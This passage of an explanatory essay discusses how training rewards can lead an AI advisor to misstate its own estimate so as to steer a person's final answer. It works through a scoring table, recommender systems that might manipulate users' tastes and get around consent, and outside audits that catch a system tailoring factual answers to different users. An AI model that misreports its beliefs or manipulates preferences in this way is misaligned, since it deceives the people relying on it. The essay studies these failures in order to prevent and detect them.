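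Separate scores can enforce this distinction. In the earlier example, a system could receive one score for its own estimate, another for its prediction of the person's response and a third for improving the person's final answer.

| What to score | Error if the system says 60 | Error if the system says 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The system's stated estimate, against the truth | 0 | 40 |
| Its forecast of the person's final answer | 0 | 0 |
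| The person's final answer, against the truth | 20 | 0 |

If developers reward the system only for the accuracy of the person's final answer, it learns to say 20. Scoring the system's estimate as well and adding the two scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With squared errors, saying 60 gives a total of 400 and saying 20 gives 1,600, but saying 52 gives the lowest total, 320, so the system would still learn to say a number slightly below 60. To prevent this, developers have to train the estimate on accuracy alone and reward improvements in the person's final answer only when they come from other things, such as clearer explanations or better evidence.

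Showing users both the forecast and the advice makes it easier for them to object to either. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether this was a real interest or an exception. They also propose asking for consent before showing something that is likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. They acknowledge that a system might get around this by first changing what people want their tastes to be and then obtaining their consent.

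A system might tell Professor Procrastinate that she has delivered comments on two of the last ten papers she agreed to read, and recommend that she decline the next request or promise a colleague a draft of her comments. She could reply that she was ill for most of that period, which might not be in the system's data. Seeing the forecast could also change what she does, since it might embarrass her into writing the comments or convince her that she never will.

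Users can't check everything themselves. Li and Yin's participants, for example, accepted made-up explanations. An outside auditor could do more if the system kept a record of its estimates. The auditor could ask the same factual question on behalf of several invented users, some of whom follow advice closely while others mostly ignore it. If the system gives one user an answer of 60 and another 20, it is changing its factual answers to suit the user.
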